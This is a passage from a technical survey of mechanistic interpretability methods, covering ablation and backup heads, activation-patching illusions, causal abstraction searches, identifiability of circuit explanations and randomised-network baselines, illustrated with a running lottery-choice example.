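Ablation can miss a component that matters. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the log-odds of the right name fell by only 5%, even though these heads had seemed to write the answer. Other heads that had contributed little before had begun to copy the name instead, and Wang and colleagues added eight of them to the circuit as "backup name movers". They guess that this behaviour comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so trains it to work without them. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in large language models.

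If a researcher ablates the head that seems to carry the safe amount and the switch point stays at 125, that result alone can't show whether the head is irrelevant or a backup component has taken over its function.

One remedy is to remove the head's contribution while holding all later heads at their values from the undamaged run, so that the backups can't react. Path patching to the output does this. The change in the answer is then the head's direct effect. This method would have revealed the name movers' importance even with the backups present. It misses any influence the head has through later heads, so it complements ordinary ablation.

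Another way to deal with backup components is to ablate components in groups, so that a backup is removed along with the component it would replace. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, which is too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes, and a greedy search, which repeatedly adds whichever component increases the discrepancy most. The greedy search found problems that the other two missed, so testing only random subsets is an easier test of completeness.

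Compensation also makes it harder to say what the model "uses". On an ordinary prompt, the model relies on the name movers, and most of the backups contribute little. An account of how the model normally decides can therefore give the backups little attention, but it would be false to say that the model could not decide without the name movers.

### When a patch creates its own route

The opposite error is a patch that succeeds although the patched direction plays no part in the ordinary decision. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch along a single direction within a component. Patching along *v*, a vector of length 1, replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it:

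*h*′ = *h* + (*v* · *h*_source − *v* · *h*)*v*.

Their smallest example is a network with one input *x*, three hidden units and one output:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), and *y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*.

The network passes its input through *h*₃. The first unit varies with the input but is not connected to the output. The second is connected but dormant, because it is always zero.

We can now patch from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The source activation is (5, 0, 5) and the original is (1, 0, 1). Their components along *v* differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the patch did not change *h*₃, the unit that normally carries the signal. Instead, the patch used the difference in the disconnected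 unit, *h*₁, to activate the dormant unit, *h*₂.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They searched automatically for a direction in the feed-forward part of layer 8 that would make the model act as though the two names had swapped places. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that feed-forward part. The table shows how far each patch reduced the log-odds of the right name, where 100% would leave the model undecided between the two names. It also includes a direction the same search found in the full activation vector leaving layer 8.

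| What the researchers patched | Reduction in log-odds | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward part | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction within it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the full vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected component | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The first two rows are a warning sign, because replacing one direction within the feed-forward part hurt the model substantially even though replacing everything in that part slightly helped it. Makelov and colleagues propose the check in the third row. The feed-forward part has 3,072 units but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations can't affect anything downstream. The check splits the direction into a connected and a disconnected component and patches along only the connected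 one, which should preserve the effect if the direction is genuine. Here the feed-forward direction lost most of its effect, while the direction in the full vector kept nearly all of its effect. A further check is whether the connected component varies between ordinary prompts. If it barely does, the model can't be using it to tell them apart.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that genuine directions also fail the check. In the small network, patching along *h*₃ gives 5, but patching along its connected component, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives only 1.8.

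That figure holds only if the component keeps its reduced length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and when (0, 0.4, 0.2) is scaled up to that length, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also passes the check, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction to project onto. The small network therefore shows how a patch can mislead, but it can't be used to judge the check.

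Their other objection is stronger. The suspicious patch in GPT-2 flipped at most 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues would call a failed search. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that moves the log-odds nearly halfway deserves attention even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Neither view justifies reporting the feed-forward direction as the model's mechanism. Researchers can avoid that mistake by checking the flipped answers, the change in log-odds, and the effect of patching the whole component, even if they still disagree about the word "illusion".

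The lottery researcher faces the same risk when an optimiser searches thousands of dimensions for a direction that changes the choice. Zezheng Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use the term "pathway exclusivity" for the assumption that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and they want authors to state this assumption openly. A control patch helps, as it did in Eftekharizadeh's tests of explanations. If the direction represents the safe amount, patching along it with activations from a lottery that has a different prize but the same safe amount should have almost no effect on the choice.

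### What a certificate of fidelity covers

Patch effects are averages over a sample of prompts, and researchers often watch the average as it accumulates. If they stop when it looks good, an ordinary 95% confidence interval no longer has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this problem. The researcher first declares a population of prompts, a population of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, such as the normalised patch effect with values outside that range cut off. The quantity of interest is the mean score μ over both populations. Asiaee then computes an interval *C*ₙ after each test *n* such that

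P(μ lies in *C*ₙ for every *n*) ≥ 95%.

Because the guarantee holds for all sample sizes at once, the researcher can check after every prompt and stop at any time. The simplest version has a half-width of

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2*n*), with δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²*n*²).

The δₙ are shares of the permitted 5% error and add up to 5% over all *n*. After 2,000 tests, the interval is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 for an interval of the same type that allows researchers to check the results only once. A more elaborate version adapts to how much the scores vary and narrows the interval to about ±0.005 in Asiaee's tests on GPT-2. Researchers may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided they reweight the results to match the declared population.

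On the name task, Asiaee copied the activations of sets of heads from clean prompts into runs on corrupted ones. A 13-head circuit recovered 97.2% of the clean behaviour on average, and 102 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90%. But three name-mover heads alone recovered 96.4%. Those heads are near the end of the pathway, so their clean activations already contain the result of the earlier steps, just as restoring the last row of the lottery table restores the answer in any model. Researchers could therefore certify a recovery of 96% and still know almost nothing about how the model worked out which name to move.

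The declared populations affect the result more than the sampling error does. In a separate experiment on a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee compared the network with a simplified version that kept half the units of one layer. The two agreed 99.0% of the time when the test swapped each unit's activation with a probability of 10%, and 68.9% of the time when the probability was 50%. Both figures are accurate, and a paper could report either. Cutting the score off at 0 and 1 can also hide problems. If a patch has an effect of 1.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest, the raw average and the cut-off average are both 0.5, and neither shows that the patch has the opposite of the expected effect on half the prompts.

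Asiaee says that the method estimates a causal quantity but does not establish that the proposed explanation captures the causal structure. The method would give a very narrow interval around the effect of the misleading direction in GPT-2.

### Decisions that run through written text

The methods so far trace one pass through the network, from a prompt to a single token. A model that reasons before it answers makes thousands of passes, and patching position by position fails once two runs have produced different words, because their positions no longer correspond.

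Researchers can instead treat the model's written working as a component. Suppose a model takes the lottery in 90% of runs when the safe amount is 20 and in 20% when it is 50. The researcher keeps the working from the runs with 20, changes the amount in the prompt to 50 and asks only for the final answer. If the model still takes the lottery 80% of the time, 10 points of the 70-point difference come directly from the prompt and the other 60 come through the working. The mismatch between prompt and working might disturb the model, so the reverse swap is a useful check. With 100 runs per condition, the 10-point effect has a standard error of 5 points, so even this coarse division needs many runs.

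To find out which sentences in a model's reasoning affected its final answer, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had the model rewrite its reasoning 100 times from a chosen sentence onwards. They compared the final answers after the original sentence with those after sentences of a different meaning. The most influential sentences typically set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. The researchers also blocked later tokens from attending to a given sentence and measured how the probabilities of the following sentences changed, which indicates which steps build on it.

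Resampling has an advantage over editing by hand because the alternatives are things the model might have written. But it takes a lot of computation, since a chain of 300 sentences needs 30,000 continuations. Compensation is also a problem again, this time in the text. If the sentence that compares the two amounts is removed, the model may make the comparison a few lines later, and the removed sentence will look unimportant.

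Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes for hints suggest that the text may omit the decisive step, so a full trace also needs activations. The classifier that Wang, He and colleagues trained on chains of thought uses both text and activations, but it classifies whether the reasoning is faithful and doesn't trace how the model reached its answer. A researcher could use resampling to find the few sentences where the model's choice shifts, then patch activations only there. This would give a detailed account of only a small part of the decision process.

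When a model uses tools, part of its decision pathway lies outside the network. If the model calls a calculator to work out the lottery's average value, the researcher can replace the returned 50 with 30 and see whether the choice changes. Changing the model's activations may lead it to send the calculator a different calculation or search for a different page, and the reply then depends on software whose workings the activations don't record. The researcher can keep tool replies fixed by replaying stored ones, but only for requests the model made in the original run. If an intervention leads to a new request, the researcher has to let the tool answer and count its reply as part of the pathway.

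## Testing whether a model carries out a proposed decision procedure

Activation patching can locate where the safe amount affects the choice, but it can't show what the network computes from that amount. To test a hypothesis about that computation, a researcher writes down a complete decision procedure, such as "work out the utility of each option and take the higher one", and matches each intermediate value in the procedure to part of the network's activations. The researcher then changes a value and its matching activations in the same way and checks whether the procedure and the network still give the same result. If they agree under every such change, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that also predicts the effects of interventions.

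Of the methods covered so far, causal abstraction comes closest to what psychologists need, because it describes the model with a procedure they might also propose for people, whereas a circuit only lists components. The hard part is matching the procedure to the model's activations.

### Swapping the safe amount between two lotteries

Suppose the researcher suspects that the model uses a curved utility function and has a candidate for the part of the activations that represents the safe amount. The base prompt offers 50 tokens for certain or a 50% chance of 150, and the source prompt offers 100 for certain or the same lottery. The researcher runs the source prompt and stores that part of the activations, then runs the base prompt and replaces the same part with the stored values.

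Before the swap, a network with the curved utility takes the lottery, because 150 is above its switch point of 125. After the swap, it should treat the safe amount as 100, which raises the switch point to 250, so it should take the safe option. A network with the fixed cut-off never uses the safe amount, so it should take the lottery before and after the swap.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the procedure's prediction. The table shows six invented trials. Each trial swaps in only the safe amount and keeps the prize from the base prompt.

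| Base prompt (safe amount, prize) | Safe amount swapped in | Curved utility predicts | Fixed cut-off predicts | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 150 | 100 | safe | lottery | safe |
| 50, 100 | 20 | lottery | safe | lottery |
| 50, 200 | 100 | safe | lottery | lottery |
| 20, 40 | 50 | safe | safe | safe |
| 100, 300 | 50 | lottery | lottery | lottery |
| 50, 60 | 100 | safe | safe | safe |

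The curved utility has an IIA of 5/6, or 83%, and the cut-off has 4/6, or 67%. The last three trials inflate both figures, because neither procedure predicts that the swap will change the answer in those trials. A swap that did nothing would still give the curved utility an IIA of 50%. On the three trials that separate the procedures, the curved utility scores 67% and the cut-off 33%, but three trials are far too few to choose between them. Researchers who report an IIA should therefore also report it for only the trials where the procedure predicts a change.

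We can distinguish these two procedures with ordinary prompts, but the swap adds evidence about the inside of the network. Millière and Buckner list three conditions that philosophers commonly set for saying that an activation pattern represents something: the pattern carries information about it, influences behaviour in a task-relevant way, and can be wrong about it. A probe tests only the first condition, while a successful swap also tests the second. The swap bears on the third as well, because the network treats a safe amount of 50 as though it were 100.

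### Searching for the right part of the activations

A network usually spreads a value over many numbers, so the researcher can't just pick out the ones that represent the safe amount. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find them by training. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and is also the most serious critique of it.

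The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions *k* for the variable. An orthogonal matrix *W*, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, turns the activations *h* into new coordinates *z* = *Wh*. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Compute *z* for a base prompt and a source prompt.
2. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the base prompt's *z* with those of the source prompt, which gives *z*′.
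3. Turn the result back into activations, *h*′ = *W*ᵀ*z*′, and let the network finish its run.
4. Adjust *W* so that the network gives a higher probability to the answer the procedure predicts.

The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs of prompts not used in the training. With *k* = 1, the method searches for a single direction to patch along, so it carries the risk Makelov and colleagues identified, that the patch activates a dormant route.

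Geiger and colleagues' original experiments included a small network that compared pairs of items. In 2023 Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS, a version that sets *k* automatically during training, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The studies of lotteries and money games described earlier relied on steering, which doesn't test a complete procedure.

### A map that can fit any procedure

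DAS adjusts the map between procedure and network until the two agree, so a high IIA may come from what the map has learned rather than from how the network decides. Restricting the map to a rotation limits this problem. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can instead be any reversible function, any procedure that gives the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs counts as a causal abstraction of it.

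The proof also assumes that different prompts never produce identical activations, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer. The network must be large enough to hold the procedure's steps in the right order, and the inputs must be ones that can be numbered one by one, as texts can. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models come close to meeting these conditions.

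The cut-off network shows how such a map can produce a false match. The network's activations may record the safe amount even though the network never uses it. Suppose the map puts one copy of the safe amount in the swapped coordinates and everything else about the prompt, including a second copy, in the remaining ones. After the swap, the first copy is 100 and the second is still 50. No ordinary prompt produces this combination, so the map can turn it into any activations, including those that a lottery with a prize of 100 would produce. The network applies its cut-off of 125 to them and takes the safe option, as the curved utility predicts, but only because the map did the calculation.

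Comparing answers on ordinary prompts would show that this particular network does not use the curved utility, but it would miss a network that gives the same answers as the curved utility and computes them differently.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such a map, since a proof that one exists doesn't guarantee this. In one task, a small network had to judge whether the items matched in both of two pairs or in neither. With the most flexible map, they reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

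They also used the task of choosing between two names, this time with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed procedure had one intermediate variable, whether the names came in the order A-B-A-B or A-B-B-A. The swapped part took up half of the activation vector, and the researchers trained each map on a million swaps. At every model size, the flexible map reached an IIA of essentially 100% on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task.

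The flexible maps did not fit one procedure for the matching task, which copies the first item and does the rest in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 swaps, the flexible map got over 99% of them right, presumably by memorising them. So a flexible map can fail to fit a procedure in practice, but a successful fit is only weak evidence that the network uses the procedure.

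### What it costs to restrict the map

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. The Pythia results give this some support. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the name task after about 3,000 steps of training. IIA with a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy, while IIA with a flexible enough map was nearly 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear maps but admit that they can't justify the preference formally. Even the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself.

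A linear map can also miss a variable that the network uses. In the matching task, flexible maps did almost perfectly at all three layers, but linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at the first two. A researcher who tried only linear maps might conclude that the network had finished with the two comparisons by the third layer. If a linear map fails, the network may not use the procedure, or it may store the variable in a form the map can't isolate.

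This matters for lotteries because Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models represent numbers along a helix. A search for a single direction could easily miss a safe amount stored this way. With more dimensions, a linear map could capture the whole helix, but the swap could also transfer more information unrelated to the safe amount.

Testing the map on new material is more informative. In the main name experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested on sets with no names in common, they could no longer fit the procedure to the random 410-million-parameter network. On the trained network, the flexible map still scored perfectly and the linear map reasonably well. For the lottery, a researcher could train the map on some safe amounts and wordings and test it on others. This takes more material, and the map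 might fail just because it had memorised its training examples.

Researchers can also run the whole search on a null model, such as the same network with random weights, and report both scores. An IIA of 90% means little if the null model reaches 85%. Others have proposed weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, but nobody has established how much accuracy should justify a given complexity.

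### Testing the measures on systems with known workings

Even with the right map, IIA may fail to expose a wrong procedure. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests which measures do expose one, using a benchmark of ten simulated systems. These include a gas, a population of predators and prey, a 1970s processor and a small transformer compiled from a program that ranks numbers. Each system has a correct high-level explanation and at least one deliberately broken version of it. Of more than thirty measures, only those based on causal interventions reliably distinguished the correct explanations from the broken ones. Checking that the outputs matched was not enough, and neither was checking that a probe could read the right variables.

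The researchers also planted six subtler errors in small artificial systems.

| Planted error | Detected by IIA? |
|---|---|
| A variable outside the explanation affects the output | No |
| A backup route opens only when two variables outside the explanation change | No |
| An intermediate value is wrong, but a later step compensates | No |
| The explanation gives an intermediate variable an effect it doesn't have | Yes |
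| The explanation is wrong about an intermediate value that never occurs naturally | Yes |
| The explanation leaves out an intermediate variable's real effect | No |

The first two misses occur because IIA never changes anything outside the map. The backup name movers in GPT-2 show that real networks can contain routes outside the map.

In the third test, the system doubles its input and adds 3. The wrong explanation triples the input, then multiplies by two thirds and adds 3. Swapping in the state for an input of 2 gives 7 either way, so IIA can't detect the error. In the lottery, IIA likewise can't show whether the swapped state stands for the safe amount of 50, its utility of about 19.3 or the switch point of 125, because each determines the other two. A high IIA could support the claim that the network compares the prize with some quantity that depends on the safe amount, but it would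 not show that the quantity is a utility.

The last two results are odd. An ordinary interchange test copies only states that real inputs produce, so it should miss the fifth error. It should catch the sixth, because swapping the variable would change an output that, according to the explanation, should stay the same. These results probably depend on how Méloux and colleagues implemented IIA.

Their own measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six errors. It is the average, over many random interventions, of

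*D*(values the explanation predicts, values read from the system),

where *D* measures the difference between the two and 0 means perfect agreement. CAE differs from IIA in two main ways. It sets intermediate variables to chosen values instead of only copying them from other runs. In the third test, setting the intermediate value to 6 gives 9 in the system and 7 in the wrong explanation. It also adds noise to variables outside the map, which should make no difference if the explanation is complete. Without this second feature, CAE missed the first two errors.

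About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations, but rarer errors take more, whatever the size of the network. In the transformer that ranks numbers, one wrong explanation failed only when the first number was the smallest, which happens in one case out of ten when the list has ten numbers. Detecting this error took about 2.5 times as many interventions as there were numbers in the list, so an error that appears in 1% of cases would take roughly 250.

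CAE can also show where an explanation fails. For the simulated gas, the ideal gas law had an error of about 0.02 at low density and close to 1 at high density. A researcher could find that a curved utility function describes a model's choices between small amounts but not large ones.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Méloux and colleagues designed both the measure and the tests. They wrote the correct maps by hand, whereas finding the map is the main difficulty in a language model. They also acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. The only neural network among the ten systems was the compiled transformer, which is far simpler than a trained language model. In most of the systems, the map covered every variable, so the evidence for the noise test comes largely from the planted errors.

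The noise test would also need changing for a language model. A map for the lottery might cover a few dozen dimensions, while the network uses the rest of its activations to read the prompt and answer with a letter. Random noise in those other activations could disrupt the answer whatever procedure the network uses. A fairer test would replace them with activations from a prompt that differs only in something the procedure ignores, such as the name of the currency. If the choice changes, the procedure omits something that affects the network's decision.

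## Why several explanations can pass the same tests

Several explanations can pass the same interchange test equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and the assumptions of the analysis together allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation and see whether the usual tests ruled out all but one.

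### Every explanation of a tiny network

The paper's main example is a small network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs of 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and a single output. Several combinations of simpler logical steps produce XOR, such as "at least one is 1, and not both are", so a researcher can ask which combination this network uses and where in the network it computes each step.

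Méloux and colleagues searched in both directions that researchers use. Starting from the network, they deleted every possible combination of units and connections and kept each remaining circuit that still computed XOR perfectly on its own. For each circuit, they listed every way to assign its units logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with the units' activations. Starting from an algorithm, they tried to match its intermediate steps to every group of units and kept the matches with an IIA of 100%.

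| What they counted in one XOR network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Algorithms with a perfect match, out of two tried | 2 |
| Perfect matches between those two algorithms and groups of units | 159 |

That makes more than 45,000 explanations by the first route and 159 by the second. But these counts overstate the disagreement. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas, and four had perfect matches. Two of the four, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", match the same units and differ only in which activations count as 0 and which as 1. The other two add a redundant step and differ from each other in the same way.

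Many of the gate assignments also differ only in cases that never arise. Suppose one unit stands for "not both" and another for "neither". Whenever "neither" is 1, "not both" is 1 as well, so a later unit that computes the OR of the two always gives the same result as one that copies "not both". A researcher could tell these two descriptions apart only by forcing "neither" to 1 and "not both" to 0, a combination that no input produces.

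However, some of the ambiguity is real. In the second network, either of two units could serve as the "at least one" step, and IIA gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

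Changes to training made less difference. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each, but the number stopped falling at about four gates. Training networks to a much smaller error slightly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

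### Do language models have the same problem?

A language model is far larger than these networks, which should increase the number of explanations, but it also learns far more tasks, which should reduce that number. The XOR results don't show which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers are as small as the XOR network, so this result provides little evidence about how a network's size affects the number of explanations.

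Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used an automated search to find small sets of connections that were enough for GPT-2 to choose between two names with every other connection set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. This gave two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With either set alone, GPT-2 chose the right name every time. The sets shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both.

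This overlap is twice what chance would produce, although Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. They report that the model has about 32,500 connections, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches with the penalty, 11 connections appeared in every set, whereas 20 random sets would almost certainly have none in common. Three of those 11 were enough to choose the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing all three cut its accuracy to 31.2%. The searches therefore seem to share a small core of connections, at least when the researcher treats all the sentences as one task. When Chen and colleagues separated the sentences by the order of the names, they found accurate sets that used none of the three.

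They also argue that the alternatives are all active in ordinary runs, unlike GPT-2's backup heads, which take over after ablation. But the model may not rely on a set just because that set can do the task alone. Removing the first set also left the model at 46% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing, even though nearly all of the second set was still in place. This means the two sets are not independent routes to the answer.

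Some of the variety may come from how researchers define a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that a model can process examples of the same task by different mechanisms, and that circuits for variants of one task can share few connections. The level of detail also matters. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples but also similar for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but change between examples.

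*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) applied the exhaustive approach to language models by testing every subset of a small group of neurons. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", and the correct answer is Scar. Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question asking who the main character is, and the models answered "Simba". In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing 4 of the 12 was enough to change the answer.

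Among the questions where all 12 neurons together changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough on their own in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This happened more often when the model only slightly preferred the right answer. This small study shows that 12 neurons can together change an answer even when half of them would have been enough.

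### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested each of the thousands of small volumes in the scan without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in twenty would pass by chance.

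*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result for an untrained version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Some patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests removes that result, but it doesn't help when a finding is well above chance and also appears in a random network, as with the interpretable SAE features and the flexible maps described earlier.

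The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong. The examples here apply them to the lottery.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A researcher tests 80 layers for a risk signal, and about four pass at the 5% level by chance | Corrections for multiple tests, confidence intervals, repeated runs |
| Misspecification | The search covers only single directions, but the model stores amounts along a helix | Reporting how badly the best explanation still fits |
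| Non-identifiability | Two decision rules fit every result equally well | Tests on which the rules disagree, or reporting both |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | A probe reads the safe amount, and the researcher reports that the model uses it | Measuring what the claim is about |

More data of the same kind reduces only the first of these. If two rules predict the same answer to every question in the study, collecting more answers to those questions won't distinguish between them.

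### Too many fits and too many causes

Non-identifiability has two sources, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls underspecification and overdetermination. In underspecification, the evidence is not enough to choose between candidate explanations, even if the network contains only one mechanism. In overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms, each able to produce the behaviour on its own.

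Suppose a model switches to the lottery at 50, 125 and 250 tokens when the safe amount is 20, 50 and 100. A lookup table with those three entries fits perfectly but makes no prediction for a safe amount of 70. A researcher can exclude the lookup table by restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, such as to rules with a single adjustable number. But the curved utility and the rule "take a prize of at least two and a half times the safe amount" both still fit. To separate them, the researcher has to change the probability. With a safe amount of 50 and a 25% chance of winning, the curved utility predicts a switch at 50 × 2.5² = 312.5 tokens, while the other rule still predicts one at 125.

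Overdetermination needs a different remedy. The paper illustrates the problem with a simple network. The input *X* is 0 or 1. In the lottery example, *X* might represent whether the prize is large enough. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, both copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a proposed circuit, the researcher sets every unit outside the circuit to zero.

| Proposed circuit | Correct on ordinary inputs? | Prediction for *X* = 0 with *A* forced to 1 | Prediction for *X* = 0 with *B* forced to 1 |
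|---|---|---|---|
| *A* alone | yes | 1 | 0 |
| *B* alone | yes | 0 | 1 |
| *A* and *B* | yes | 1 | 1 |
| What the network does | | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the ordinary faithfulness test. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't help, because that rules out the full circuit, which is the correct one, and leaves *A* and *B* tied. Forcing each unit to 1 in turn does identify the full circuit, but here the researcher knew which units to force. In a language model, a second route may operate only on certain prompts, and finding the intervention that reveals it is an unsolved problem.

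### Comparing the result with a randomised network

A null model is a comparison system known to lack the proposed mechanism. For a probe, the test against randomised networks goes as follows:

1. Train the probe on the real network and record its accuracy.
2. Make *B* copies of the network with the same architecture and new random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each copy, including the training of the probe.
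4. Compute *p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 3 of 100 copies match the real network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04.

Some familiar findings are weaker under this test. At every layer of the trained BERT, probes predicted whether a film review was positive better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of the model. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomised versions, and by a much smaller margin than they beat always choosing the most common label.

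A third experiment examined the claim that language models contain a map of the world. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m. It explained about 45% of the variance using only the word vectors that enter the first layer, and still about 38% after those vectors had passed through layers with random weights. It did clearly better on the trained model's last layers than on the random ones, so the model does learn something about location, but much of the apparent map was already in the word vectors.

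The choice of null model determines what the test can show. In these experiments, the null model separates what training added from what a probe can get from the input and the architecture. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, uses random-weight models for the same purpose. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, randomise only some layers or use a partly trained version of the model. To test a circuit, they can compare it with random circuits in the same trained network. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) did this for the name task. Its circuit contained 0.4% of the model's nodes and was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits that were up to about 60% of the model's size.

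Outperforming a randomised network doesn't rule out rival explanations, since they may outperform it too. Like any probing result, this comparison also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

Comparing selected components with random ones can also fail to rule out components that matter for any answer. In another experiment, Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held on ten new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons helped the model answer, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about a particular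 capital, such as Paris. In the lottery, the equivalent check is to replace a supposed risk component's activations with those from a lottery with a different level of risk.

### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers hold that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that an explanation should find it. On this realist view, 159 perfect matches mean the test is too weak. Pragmatists ask only that an explanation let people predict and control what the network does. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

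*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side but argues that realists need identifiability too, because they can't claim to have found the true algorithm while the evidence also fits others. Pragmatists can't ignore the problem either. The circuit "*A* alone" predicts ordinary outputs perfectly, but it wrongly predicts that removing *A* will switch the output off. A pragmatic explanation is therefore reliable only for the interventions on which it has been tested.

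A study therefore needs to rule out only the remaining explanations that would change its conclusion. When a study only describes behaviour, they often wouldn't. For example, a researcher can report that a model chooses a 50% lottery only when the prize is at least two and a half times the safe amount, without establishing whether the model computes a utility. But calling the model risk-averse requires evidence that it isn't just following a two-and-a-half-times rule, because that rule ignores the probability of losing.

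Human simulation can usually meet the pragmatic standard because it aims to predict what people do, and calibration against human answers works whatever the model's mechanism. The mechanism matters for questions that no person has answered, because two explanations that passed the same tests may predict different switch points for a 25% lottery, such as 125 and 312.5.

Cognitive modelling comes closest to needing the realist standard, because the researcher wants to learn about the process itself. The explanation still doesn't have to be unique in every detail. For a theory of how people weigh risk, it doesn't matter if two heads both carry the safe amount, but it does matter if two procedures pass the tests and only one of them computes a utility. For Trott's question about "bank", every explanation that passes the tests would have to agree on whether the network separates the two meanings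 before or after it separates nouns from verbs.

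## Whether a model's pathway tells us anything about human decisions

Even if a researcher ruled out every rival account of a model's lottery choices and showed that the network computes a curved utility, a psychologist would still not know whether people do the same. More experiments on the network can't answer that question.

Matching behaviour doesn't show whether people decide the way the model does, either. If people also switch to the lottery at 125 tokens, they may be computing a utility or following the two-and-a-half-times rule.

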